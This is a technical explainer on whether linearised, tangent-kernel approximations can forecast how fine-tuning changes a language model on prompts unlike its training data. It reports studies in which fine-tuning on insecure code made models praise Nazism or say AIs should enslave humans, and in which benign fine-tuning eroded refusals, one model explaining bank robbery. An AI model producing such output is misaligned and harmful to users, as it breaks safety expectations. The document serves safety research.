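# Linearised approximations for predicting how fine-tuning changes a model outside its training data

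## The question and the background it needs

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data. Developers fine-tune language models to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or do one customer's job well, and the training usually changes the model's weights, its internal numbers, only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance, so developers might be able to predict a fine-tuning run's effects in advance by measuring how the model's outputs respond to tiny changes in its weights. Researchers call this a linearised or first-order approximation, and the theory behind it is called the neural tangent kernel. The case of most interest for safety, and a hard one to predict, is a prompt that looks nothing like the fine-tuning data, on which nobody meant the model to change.

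### Weights, logits and log-probabilities

A language model is a function with very many adjustable weights; OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 175 billion. It takes in a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a real number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities for the next token by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. To write an answer, the software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

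The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the earlier ones. Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of that product, the log-probability, because it turns the product into a sum. Log-probabilities are never above zero. A probability of one half has a log-probability of about −0.69, and a probability of one in 10,000 has one of about −9.2. Adding 2 to the second log-probability is a large change that multiplies the probability by 7.4, but the answer would still appear only about once in 1,350 tries.

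Many experiments track a log-probability margin, which is how much more log-probability a model gives to one fixed answer than to another. For example, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) pairs a harmful and a harmless answer to each question in a set and measures the margin between them. Margins are appealing partly because they change smoothly with the weights and so have a slope that one can compute, unlike the share of answers that a judge labels harmful.

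### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. The result, called a base model, continues text more readily than it answers questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

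Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest kind of further training. The developer supplies prompts with example answers, and training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative log-probability of those answers. At each step the software computes the gradient of the loss, a list of slopes with one entry per weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Preference training uses comparisons in which people or other models mark one of two answers as better. The developer can then train a second model to score answers and optimise the original model against those scores, or can use a method such as direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model directly to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, which are scored, for example by a scoring model or an automatic check of a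 mathematical solution, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Safety fine-tuning, which aims to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends, can use any of these methods.

Supervised fine-tuning is more convenient for a forecaster than reinforcement learning because its dataset exists before the run begins. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the training texts while it is changing, so nobody can list them in advance.

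Fine-tuning by any method changes a model's weights from θ0 to θ0 + Δθ. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the form Δθ can take. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each original weight matrix W0 and trained only an addition BA, the product of a tall thin matrix B and a short wide matrix A. They found that for matrices with 12,288 rows, B needed only one or two columns and A the same number of rows. A square matrix of that size has about 151 million entries, while B and A with two columns and two rows have 49,152 in total. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. Much of the research on fine-tuning now uses LoRA because it needs few computing resources.

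A LoRA update can be large even though it has few free parameters, because the entries of B and A can be large. *Memorization* (2025) compares a LoRA update of a Llama model with the original weights, entry by entry, and finds that the vast majority of the changes are proportionally small. This gives some support for a linear forecast, but only limited support, because an output depends on billions of weights and many tiny changes can add up if they shift the output in the same direction.

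### Prompts outside the fine-tuning data

The training distribution is the source of the training examples, and a prompt lies outside it if that source would rarely or never produce such a prompt. Here, that source is the fine-tuning data. A request for help with robbing a bank may be familiar to a model from its safety fine-tuning but still lie far outside a later dataset of mathematics problems. When the model is fine-tuned on that later dataset, the request is an off-target prompt, meaning that it is unlike the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuning is not intended to change how the model responds to it.

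Fine-tuning data only weakly constrain behaviour on these prompts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, points out in its research agenda *Learning Theory* that infinitely many functions agree on the training inputs but differ elsewhere, and that which one a model learns depends on the optimiser, the architecture and other design choices. Two findings show what can go wrong in practice.

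Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazi ideology or asserting that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. This effect is called emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, training on the same code did not produce similar misbehaviour when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for a security class, which makes the effect more puzzling. Misaligned answers were more common when the test questions asked for output in a format that resembled the training examples, so questions can be outside the training distribution to different degrees.

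Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for a single pass on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, and its rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in newer chat models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models, all with benign data, and in 84 of them compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Alpaca caused a rise this large in every LoRA run on the seven models of their main grid, while a set of mathematics word problems did so in only one of the eight models. Neither dataset contains anything about robbing banks, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct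 began to explain how to rob one after training on Alpaca, and still refused after training on the mathematics problems. A developer would like to know before training which dataset is the risky one.

### The first-order approximation

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and can answer only "yes" or "no". Let w be the amount by which the logit of "yes" exceeds that of "no". The log-probability of "yes" is then f(w) = −log(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0 the two answers are equally likely, so f is −0.693, and the slope of the curve there is exactly 0.5. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve by the straight line with that height and slope:

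f(0 + δ) ≈ −0.693 + 0.5δ

For a step of δ = 0.1, the linear approximation gives −0.643 and the true value is −0.644. For δ = 1, it gives −0.193 and the true value is −0.313. The step is ten times larger but the error is roughly a hundred times larger, because the leading term the approximation omits grows with the square of the step. At δ = 2 it gives +0.307, which is impossible because it corresponds to a probability of 1.36, although the approximation still correctly predicts that the log-probability increases.

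With many weights, the predicted output is likewise the starting output plus the sum of each weight's slope multiplied by its change. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) applies this expansion to the loss of a fine-tuned language model, with an error term on the order of the squared distance between the old and new weights.

How short a step must be for the linear approximation to hold has to be measured. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 100 factual prompts. For each prompt, the experimenters computed the gradient of the right answer's logit with respect to the weights of a single layer, moved the weights a set distance along that gradient, and compared the logit's actual change with the first-order prediction. The two agreed closely up to a distance of 0.01 but no longer agreed at 0.1. This is a favourable test for the approximation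 because it measures only the logit whose gradient set the direction, not the effect on any other prompt.

### What a forecast has to get right

The question is whether one can predict, before training, what a model will output on an off-target prompt after fine-tuning, given the starting weights, the fine-tuning data and the update rule.

A forecast made before training has to predict Δθ as well as its effect on the outputs. The linear theory derives Δθ from the gradients of the training examples, using the tangent kernel, which measures how far a step on one input moves the output on another. After training, a researcher can measure Δθ directly, multiply it by the slopes measured at the start and check whether the product matches the change in outputs. This is easier, but it tests only whether the model behaved linearly.

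The question must specify the update rule because different rules can change a model's behaviour outside its training data in different ways. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models to show one trait, such as cooperation or risk affinity, and measured the spillover, meaning the change in traits they had not trained. They did this with both supervised fine-tuning and a reinforcement learning method, and the two patterns of spillover had a rank correlation of only 0.42.

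A forecast can succeed in four ways, which should be kept separate because papers tend to report whichever suits their method. The least demanding is to predict the sign, meaning whether an answer will become more or less likely. Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 whether training on one trait would raise another, lower it or leave it unchanged, and its best set of forecasts got the direction right 64% of the time.

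A ranking orders prompts by how much the model's behaviour on them is predicted to change. This is enough for a developer who can test only a hundred prompts out of a million and needs to choose which ones. Judging whether the worst changes will be large enough to matter also requires an accurate forecast of their size. A high correlation does not show that the predicted sizes are right, since predictions that are all ten times too small correlate perfectly with the truth. Random variation between training runs also limits how exact a size forecast can be. Cao and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with three random seeds, and harmful compliance differed by up to 26 percentage points between runs that shared a model and a dataset.

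A forecast should also beat simple baselines. Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuned models drift in characteristic ways whatever the target trait, so a forecaster who ignores the training data and predicts the average drift will be right some of the time. Nadaf found a similar problem with gradients. A gradient measurement at the first training step correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margin on each group of prompts later moved, but the correlation mostly reflected that some prompts move easily under either of the two datasets tested. Knowing which prompts move easily is useful, but it doesn't help in choosing between datasets.

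UK AISI asks for something stronger than any of these. In its agenda, it asks how rapidly models forget safety constraints during continual fine-tuning and whether an upper bound on that rate can be derived analytically, and says it knew of no earlier work on these questions. With such a bound, a developer could say before the run that the damage will stay below some level. The closest attempt so far concerns facts instead of safety constraints. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, point out that ranking facts by risk doesn't show how likely any one fact is to survive, and they try to bound that probability for each fact.

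### The four premises

A linear forecast of behaviour on off-target prompts needs all of the following to hold.

1. The model stays close to linear over the whole update, so that slopes measured at the starting weights still describe it at the end.
2. The approximation holds on inputs outside the fine-tuning data as well as on the training inputs.
3. Gradients at the starting weights tell which other prompts will move, and in which direction.
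4. Predicted changes in log-probability become changes in what the model actually writes.

One premise can hold while another fails. Su and Zhang's first-order model predicted the effect of small deliberate changes to the weights with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but all five of their preregistered forecasts of forgetting failed on new data. In their smallest model, forgetting a single fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked the approximation. Nadaf's gradient reading tracked the margins well, which supports the third premise, but the models' behaviour did not match the margins. The first training step on insecure code pushed the margins further towards harmful answers than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. But when the fine-tuned models wrote freely, those trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers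 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version.

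## The linearised model and the tangent kernel

For an input x, let f0(x) be the starting model's output and J(x) its Jacobian, a table of slopes with one row for each output and one column for each weight. For a weight change Δθ, the linearised model is then

prediction for x = f0(x) + J(x)Δθ

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that a linearised model is linear in the changes to its weights but usually not in its inputs. J(x) can depend on the wording of a prompt in as complicated a way as the network itself does. The approximation assumes only that the slopes in J(x) stay constant as the weights change.

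### From one gradient step to a kernel

Take an output that is a single number, such as a log-probability margin, so that J(x) has one row. Suppose that training takes one gradient step on an example x′ whose output should be y, and that the loss is the squared loss ½(f(x′) − y)². By the chain rule, a step with learning rate η changes the weights by

Δθ = η J(x′)ᵀ (y − f0(x′))

Putting this into the linearised model gives the change in the output on any other input x:

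change at x = η K(x, x′) (y − f0(x′)), where K(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ

K is the tangent kernel. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced it and showed that it determines how training on a dataset changes a network's outputs outside that dataset. K(x, x′) is large when both outputs depend strongly on the same weights in the same direction. It is negative when a step that raises one output lowers the other, and zero when a step on one has no net effect on the other. The tutorial *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* suggests reading K as the network's measure of similarity. For example, K could be used to check whether a picture of a lion in the snow is more similar, for a given network, to a husky in the snow or to a lion in grass.

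### Training to the end is kernel regression

For a whole dataset, X denotes the stacked training inputs, Y their targets and J(X) their Jacobians, with one row per example. Each gradient step adds a multiple of each row of J(X) to the weights. In the linearised model these rows never change, so after any number of steps the total weight change has the form Δθ = J(X)ᵀα, where α contains one number per example.

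If training continues until the model fits every target, J(X)Δθ must equal Y − f0(X). Substituting for Δθ gives K(X,X)α = Y − f0(X), where K(X,X) is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training examples. Solving for α and returning to the linearised model gives the prediction for a new input:

f(x) = f0(x) + K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ (Y − f0(X))

This is kernel regression, which statisticians used long before deep learning. The rightmost factor, Y − f0(X), is the change that training has to make on each example, so training on data that the model already fits perfectly changes nothing. The inverse K(X,X)⁻¹ converts these required changes into α, a weight for each example. It also accounts for overlap between examples, so two near-duplicates share the weight that one would need alone. K(x,X) determines how much each example's weight changes the output at the new input x. The term f0(x) is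 the model's output at x before training.

A forecast for fine-tuning has to include the starting model's output, f0, because it is most of what we know about how the fine-tuned model will respond to an off-target prompt. Introductions to the tangent kernel often drop f0 because they start from networks with random weights, where its average is zero.

K(X,X) has an inverse only if no training Jacobian is a linear combination of the others. This usually holds for large models because they have far more weights than training examples. However, near-duplicate examples can make K(X,X) nearly singular, and small errors in the kernel then cause large errors in the forecast.

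Real training usually stops before a perfect fit. Lee and colleagues give the solution at any time t, which replaces K(X,X)⁻¹ with K(X,X)⁻¹(I − e^(−ηK(X,X)t)), where I is the identity matrix. The fastest changes are those that many training examples reinforce, which Jacot and colleagues identify with the largest principal components of the kernel. A run that stops early has made mostly these changes.

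A developer can also add a penalty of (λ/2)‖Δθ‖² to keep the weights near their starting values. K(X,X)⁻¹ then becomes (K(X,X) + λI)⁻¹, which shrinks the predicted change. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) studies this penalty with squared loss and derives an upper bound on the gap between the real and linearised models. The bound applies to outputs on the training inputs and grows with training time.

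### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights and one training input, where the Jacobian is (1, 0) and the output must rise by 1. Then K(X,X) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, so α = 1 and Δθ = (1, 0). Training increases the first weight by 1 and does not change the second.

A test input with Jacobian (0.6, 0.8) has a kernel value of 0.6 with the training input, so the linearised model predicts that its output will rise by 0.6. A test input with Jacobian (0, 1) has a kernel value of 0, so the model predicts no change, however long training continues.

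Now suppose the developer wants to prevent the spillover of 0.6 and adds the affected input to the training data, with its current output as the target. The first weight must still rise by 1, and 0.6 times the first change plus 0.8 times the second must equal 0, so Δθ = (1, −0.75). The output for the input with Jacobian (0, 1), which the original dataset left unchanged, now falls by 0.75. Protecting one prompt can therefore change the output for another. In the formula, K(X,X)⁻¹ produces this effect by giving the added example a negative coefficient. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* describes kernel prediction as a weighted average over nearby training points, which is a good first picture, but the weights in that average can be negative.

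### Why very wide networks keep a constant kernel

Everything so far holds exactly for the linearised model. Whether that model describes a real network depends on how much the slopes change during training, which the original theory determines for networks with extremely wide layers.

A rough calculation shows why the linear approximation is more accurate for wider networks. Suppose an output depends on n weights, each with a slope of 1/√n and a curvature of the same size, and ignore interactions between weights. With 100 weights, each slope is 0.1. Gradient descent can raise the output by 1 by moving every weight by 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The curvature adds an error of about 0.05, and each slope changes by 10%. With 10,000 weights, each slope is 0.01, and moving every weight by 0.01 raises the output by 1. The error falls to about 0.005, and each slope changes by 1%. As n grows,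 each weight moves less to produce the same change in output, so the Jacobian and the kernel stay closer to constant.

Jacot and colleagues proved that, for fully connected networks with random starting weights, the kernel converges to a fixed function as the width n goes to infinity and stays constant during training. This function depends on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. Lee and colleagues proved that, with squared loss and a small enough learning rate, the gap between the real and linearised outputs shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and stays that small throughout training. Their theorem covers any fixed input of bounded size, not only the training inputs, so the first two premises of a linear forecast are proven in this idealised case.

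They also trained networks of finite width. One was a convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image set. The linearised model closely followed this network on both training and test images. In their experiments, the approximation error fell as the networks became wider and grew with dataset size.

Width is not the underlying cause, however. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any smooth model can train in the lazy regime if its output starts near zero and one multiplies it by a large enough constant. A small movement of the weights then produces all the change that training asks for. For squared loss, they give a condition that guarantees lazy training:

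‖f0(X) − Y‖ × (size of the curvature) / (size of the slope)² is much less than 1

Dividing the distance to the targets by the slope gives roughly how far the weights have to move. Dividing the curvature by the slope gives the relative change in slope per unit of movement. Multiplying the two gives the fraction by which the slope will have changed by the end of training. A small fraction is sufficient but not necessary for the linear approximation to hold, and this condition depends only on the model near its starting weights.

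Fine-tuning has an advantage here, because a pretrained model may already be close to its targets. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) proves that fine-tuning stays linear if an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the new task perfectly when given a suitable prompt, and if some technical conditions hold. The assumption about prompting is reasonable for judging whether a film review is positive, but it seems much less reasonable for training a model to do what it would otherwise avoid, such as slipping security holes into code.

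If the kernel stayed constant during pretraining, as the infinite-width theory implies, a pretrained network would have the same kernel as a random one and would have learned no useful internal features. Commenters on *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* raised this objection, saying that the theory cannot explain feature learning or transfer learning. Chizat and colleagues found that image networks performed worse when forced into the lazy regime, which makes it unlikely that lazy training explains the success of deep learning in general. A forecast for fine-tuning therefore has to use the Jacobian measured at the pretrained weights, and it needs only the much weaker assumption that this Jacobian stays nearly constant during the short fine-tuning run. Experiments are needed to determine whether real fine-tuning satisfies this assumption.

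### Three predictions from the same slopes

Researchers use J(x) to make three different predictions, and success at one does not imply success at the others. The two-weight model can show the difference if its test output curves slightly. When the two weights change by a and b, the training output rises by a and the test output rises by 0.6a + 0.8b − 0.2a². The test output's Jacobian at the start is still (0.6, 0.8). Training takes 20 gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

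| Prediction | Available before training? | Rise on the test input |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one gradient step, multiplied by 20 | Yes | 1.20 |
| Full kernel solution, assuming a perfect fit | Yes | 0.60 |
| J(x)Δθ, using the measured Δθ | No | 0.53 |
| Actual result | – | 0.37 |

The one-step prediction is a forecast because it needs only the starting weights and the training examples. It is very accurate for a single step, giving 0.060 here when the true change is 0.058. Multiplying it by the number of steps overestimates the change, because the error on the training input shrinks as the model learns and each step is smaller than the last. After 100 steps the multiplied forecast would be 6, although the linearised model never passes 0.6. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) gives a similar warning about pretraining. The error of a first-order approximation is at most half the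 maximum curvature times the squared size of the change, but this bound does not justify using a score measured at one checkpoint to predict the outcome 200 steps later. One-step predictions are therefore safer for ranking prompts than for estimating how much the model's output on each will change.

The full kernel solution also gives a forecast, one that accounts for shrinking errors and interactions between examples. It can fail because the slopes change during training, or because the real run, unlike the idealised one, uses a different optimiser, takes large steps or stops early. In the example, the early stop explains the difference between 0.60 and 0.53, and using the formula with a stopping time would have removed it.

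J(x)Δθ uses the weight change measured after training, so it is a check rather than a forecast. It is valid for any optimiser and any dataset because the measured weight change already includes their effects. Its only source of error is the linearisation, which here accounts for the difference of about 0.15 between 0.53 and the actual 0.37. If the check fails on some prompt, slopes at the starting weights do not describe the change there, and a forecast that gets the size of the change right does so by luck.

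Malladi and colleagues ran both the kernel solution and the after-training check on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights that fills in missing words. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with 64 training examples per label. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 48.1% to 67.9%. The linearised model reached 55.1% with the weight change measured after fine-tuning, while a kernel solution reached 60.8%. The kernel's accuracy shows that the starting gradients contain much of the information needed for the task, but not that fine-tuning used them in that way. The researchers had also tuned the kernel's settings for accuracy on held-out examples, which is sensible for building a classifier but differs from tuning them to reproduce the fine-tuned model's answers, including its mistakes.

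### Cross-entropy loss

Language models train on cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the right token, rather than on squared loss. The one-step formula is almost the same, but the error on each logit is now the target (1 for the right token and 0 for every other) minus the model's current probability for that token. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.2, training pushes its logit up with a strength of 0.8, and if the probability is already 0.99, the strength is only 0.01. Training therefore pushes hardest on surprising text. The same decomposition is the basis for studying how training on a single example changes the model's outputs on other prompts.

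The formula for the end of training no longer applies. A perfect fit now means a probability of exactly 1, which requires an infinite gap between logits, so there is no finite Y to put in the formula. Lee and colleagues saw some logits grow indefinitely in such runs. They also found that the linearised model's error grew much larger late in training if the two models had already diverged. A forecaster has to specify when training stops and compute the linearised model's training step by step up to that point, for example by training it directly, as they did.

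The forecaster must also choose which output to linearise. In the earlier example with one weight, linearising the log-probability gave an impossible probability of 1.36. Linearising the difference between the logits would have been exact, because that difference was the weight itself. Forecast logits also always give valid probabilities, because the softmax converts them. But a linear forecast of logits needs a Jacobian row for every token in the vocabulary, while the log-probability of a fixed answer needs only one.

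### LoRA and Adam

With LoRA, the kernel has to use gradients with respect to the small matrices B and A instead of the large matrix W. One of the two starts at zero and the other at random values. At initialisation, only the zero matrix has a nonzero gradient, which is the gradient for W multiplied by the random matrix, so LoRA starts from a random projection of the full gradient.

Malladi and colleagues used this to prove that the LoRA kernel is close to the full one on the fine-tuning examples, provided that the rank (the number of columns in B) is not too small. Their proof relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that random projection roughly preserves inner products. The error it allows scales with the lengths of the two gradients, not with the kernel value, so a kernel value near zero could change noticeably when B has only one or two columns, as it sometimes did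 in Hu and colleagues' work. Forecasters rely on such near-zero values to conclude that an off-target prompt is safe.

LoRA also adds its own nonlinearity, because the weight change BA is a product of two matrices that both change during training. A check done after training can avoid this by computing BA and combining it with the derivatives with respect to W. The remaining error then comes from the network rather than from LoRA's parameterisation.

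Adam, an optimiser that developers often use for language models, changes the kernel more drastically. It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Early in training with a small learning rate, this leaves little more than the sign of the gradient, so every weight moves by about the same amount. Malladi and colleagues derived the matching kernel:

K_sign(x, x′) = J(x) sign(J(x′))ᵀ

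Here x′ is the training example and x is the input of interest. Suppose the Jacobian is (1, 0.01) at x′, rather than (1, 0), and (0, 1) at x. If plain gradient descent raises the output at x′ by 1, the output at x rises by only 0.01. With sign-based steps, the second weight moves as far as the first, and the output at x rises by 0.99. A forecaster who used the ordinary kernel for a run with Adam would therefore predict almost no change at x, when the output there rises almost as much as at x′.

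The sign-based kernel is also asymmetric. Training on the first input changes the model's output on the second a great deal, but the reverse effect would be tiny. With one example per step, the size of the training error doesn't affect the update, so an example that the model nearly fits moves the parameters as far as one that it gets badly wrong. With several examples per step, the optimiser takes the sign of their combined gradient, so the total effect is no longer a sum of separate contributions from each example.

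This kernel is harder to use than the ordinary one. When sorting questions into six types, with 16 training examples per type, its accuracy was 22.7%, against 79.6% for fine-tuning with Adam. A symmetric variant, which takes signs on both sides and has less theoretical justification, reached 58.1%. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the unusual solver that asymmetric kernels require sometimes causes such failures. They also cite concurrent work which found that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large, so forecasting a long run requires simulating the optimiser on the linearised model.

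### Identical outputs, different Jacobians

All of these predictions require access to the starting model's weights. Testing the model on more prompts is not a substitute, because two models can give identical outputs on every input and still respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

Suppose a model has three weights, a, b and c, and maps two numbers, x1 and x2, to the output a·b·x1 + c·x2. One copy has a = 1, b = 1 and c = 1, and a second has a = 10, b = 0.1 and c = 1. Both compute x1 + x2, so their outputs are the same on every input. But the kernel between inputs x and x′ is (a² + b²)x1x1′ + x2x2′, and a² + b² is 2 in the first copy and 100.01 in the second.

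Suppose we train both copies on the input (1, 1) until the output for that input has risen by 1. The linear forecast for the input (0, 1) is a rise of 1/3 in the first copy and 1/101.01, or about 0.01, in the second. Gradient descent with very small steps gives rises of 0.27 and 0.01. In the second copy, nearly all of the change comes from b, whose slope is ten times larger than c's, and c barely changes.

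Real networks can also be rescaled without changing their outputs. *Neural Teleportation* (2020) rescales a network's weights and activation functions in this way, and finds that the original and the rescaled copy train differently. *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) searches among equivalent sets of weights for one with a larger gradient, to speed up training. A customer or auditor who can only query a model therefore cannot work out the gradients with respect to its weights, which the linear forecast requires, however many queries they make.

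### What the calculation costs

Each row of the Jacobian has one entry per model weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per entry, a row takes up 16 gigabytes. The insecure-code dataset of Betley and colleagues has 6,000 fine-tuning examples, and storing one row for each would take 96 terabytes.

Treating every logit as a separate output is infeasible. If each example had 100 tokens and the vocabulary 100,000, the kernel matrix would have 60 billion rows and as many columns. Even for RoBERTa-base and tasks with at most six possible answers, Malladi and colleagues said the kernel required a lot of computation, and they capped their test sets at 1,000 examples to save time. Researchers working with larger models usually reduce each answer to one number, such as its log-probability, and then use one of two shortcuts.

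The Jacobian-vector product computes J(x)v for a chosen direction v in weight space without building J(x). As the software runs the model on x, it tracks how fast each intermediate result would change if the weights moved along v. This takes a small multiple of the time of an ordinary run, so the after-training check, which uses v = Δθ, is practical even for a large model.

The full kernel solution needs many such products, alternating with ordinary backward passes, which compute J(X)ᵀα. Training the linearised model directly takes a similar amount of computation. Either method can take as much computation as the fine-tuning run it is meant to predict, so a developer with one dataset in mind might do better to fine-tune the model and test it.

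Random projection makes gradients small enough to store and reuse. Each gradient is multiplied by a fixed random matrix, and only the resulting short list of numbers is kept. With 8,192 numbers per list, each gradient shrinks from 16 gigabytes to 16 kilobytes, and inner products between the lists approximate the kernel. A developer could store the projected gradients of a million off-target prompts and compare every new dataset with them, using one backward pass per new example. The comparison is valid only for the starting model used to compute the gradients.

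For gradients scaled to length 1, projection to 8,192 numbers adds a typical error of about 0.011 to each kernel value. The method can therefore find prompts that overlap strongly with the fine-tuning data, but it cannot distinguish an overlap of 0.005 from none. Such small overlaps can still add up over thousands of examples that push in the same direction. Averaging a dataset's gradients before comparing them helps to reveal this shared push, but hides which examples are responsible. The sign-based kernels for Adam are harder to compute. Malladi and colleagues could not use Jacobian-vector products for their symmetric version, which needed substantially more memory and time.

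## When fine-tuning stays close to linear

The first assumption of a linear forecast is that slopes measured at the starting weights still describe the model when fine-tuning ends. This depends on how far the weights move and how quickly the slopes change along the way. The usual defence, that fine-tuning barely moves the weights, addresses only the distance, and the slopes may change quickly even over a short one.

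Suppose two models each have one weight and a starting slope of 1, and fine-tuning raises the weight by 0.1. The linear forecast for both is a 0.1 rise in output. In the first model, the slope grows by 1 per unit of weight change, so it ends at 1.1 and the output rises by 0.105. In the second, the slope grows by 20 per unit, so it ends at 3 and the output rises by 0.2, twice the forecast. The forecast is less accurate for the second model because its slope changes more, even though the weight moves equally far in both.

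The leading error of the linear forecast is ½ΔθᵀHΔθ, where Δθ is the change in the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. This term depends only on curvature along the direction of the update, so a model can be sharply curved in most directions and still behave almost linearly during a particular fine-tuning run. The length of Δθ is a poor guide to the error, both because the error depends on the update's direction and because rescaling a network's layers can change that length without changing any output.

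Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA and measured both how far the weights moved and the linearised model's error. They measured the error as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the fine-tuned and linearised models' predictions, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. On CoLA, a task that involves telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, the weights moved a distance of 0.96 and the divergence was 0.21. In a run on the film reviews in SST-2, the divergence was higher, at 0.32, even though a penalty held the weights to a distance of 0.29.

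### How to measure departures from linearity

The most direct measure is the linearisation error, the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearised models on the same input. This error means little without comparison to the change that fine-tuning caused. An error of 0.1 in a log-probability margin is negligible if fine-tuning moved the margin by 5, but if it moved the margin by only 0.1, the linearised model may have predicted no change at all.

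Kernel change is a less direct measure. The experimenter computes the tangent kernel for a fixed set of prompts before and after training, then compares the two tables of values entry by entry or by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the tables when each is treated as one long vector. The cosine similarity equals 1 whenever one kernel is a positive multiple of the other, so it does not detect changes in overall size.

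Many papers instead report a linearised model's accuracy, or how often it picks the right label. This is the least strict of the measures, because a classifier only needs to rank the right label first. Its outputs can therefore differ greatly from the fine-tuned model's without lowering its accuracy. Two models with 80% accuracy may also get different examples wrong.

### Fourteen classification tasks

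Malladi and colleagues measured kernel change and the accuracy of linearised models in their 2022–2023 work on RoBERTa-base, a small model by today's standards. They used 14 classification tasks, eight with single sentences, such as sorting news by topic, and six with sentence pairs, such as spotting paraphrases. For each task, they drew five training sets, each with 16 or 64 examples per label.

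A task counted as solved by the kernel if the kernel's accuracy reached 90% of the fine-tuned model's. The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and in 8 of those 12 the fine-tuning run also passed the tests for linearity. On SST-2 with 64 examples per label, fine-tuning with plain gradient descent reached 89.7% and the kernel 89.2%. On a second set of film reviews with 16 examples per label, the kernel did better than fine-tuning (84.7% against 83.2%). It did much worse at sorting questions by type (77.8% against 93.2%, with 64 examples per label) and on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another (65.5% against 77.3%).

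The two tests for linearity were loose. A run passed the first if the linearised model, given the weight change measured after training, recovered at least half of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added. It passed the second if the kernel's entries changed on average by less than twice their starting size, so a typical entry could almost triple. The researchers say they set these thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. A method that may miss half of the change is not much use for predicting how much a model's refusals will weaken.

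Passing one test did not imply passing the other. On MNLI, an entailment task like SNLI, with 64 examples per label and the Adam optimiser, the kernel was stable by this standard for all five training sets, but the linearised model failed for all five.

On the news-topic task, the kernel performed well, but fine-tuning with Adam was not close to linear. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the learning rate was responsible. They had chosen the rate that gave the best accuracy, which was larger than the rate at which training would have stayed linear. If they are right, linearity depends on the training settings as well as on the model and the task, and developers who tune those settings for performance may leave the linear regime without noticing.

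Using a prompt greatly affected how closely the kernel matched fine-tuning. One can fine-tune a model like RoBERTa by adding a new output layer or by turning the task into filling in a blank. To classify a review, for example, one can add "This is" and a blank after it, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". With a new output layer, the kernel's accuracy was as much as 16 percentage points below that of fine-tuning on tasks where the gap was only 3 points with a prompt. This fits the theory, because a model that can already nearly solve the task needs to change only a little.

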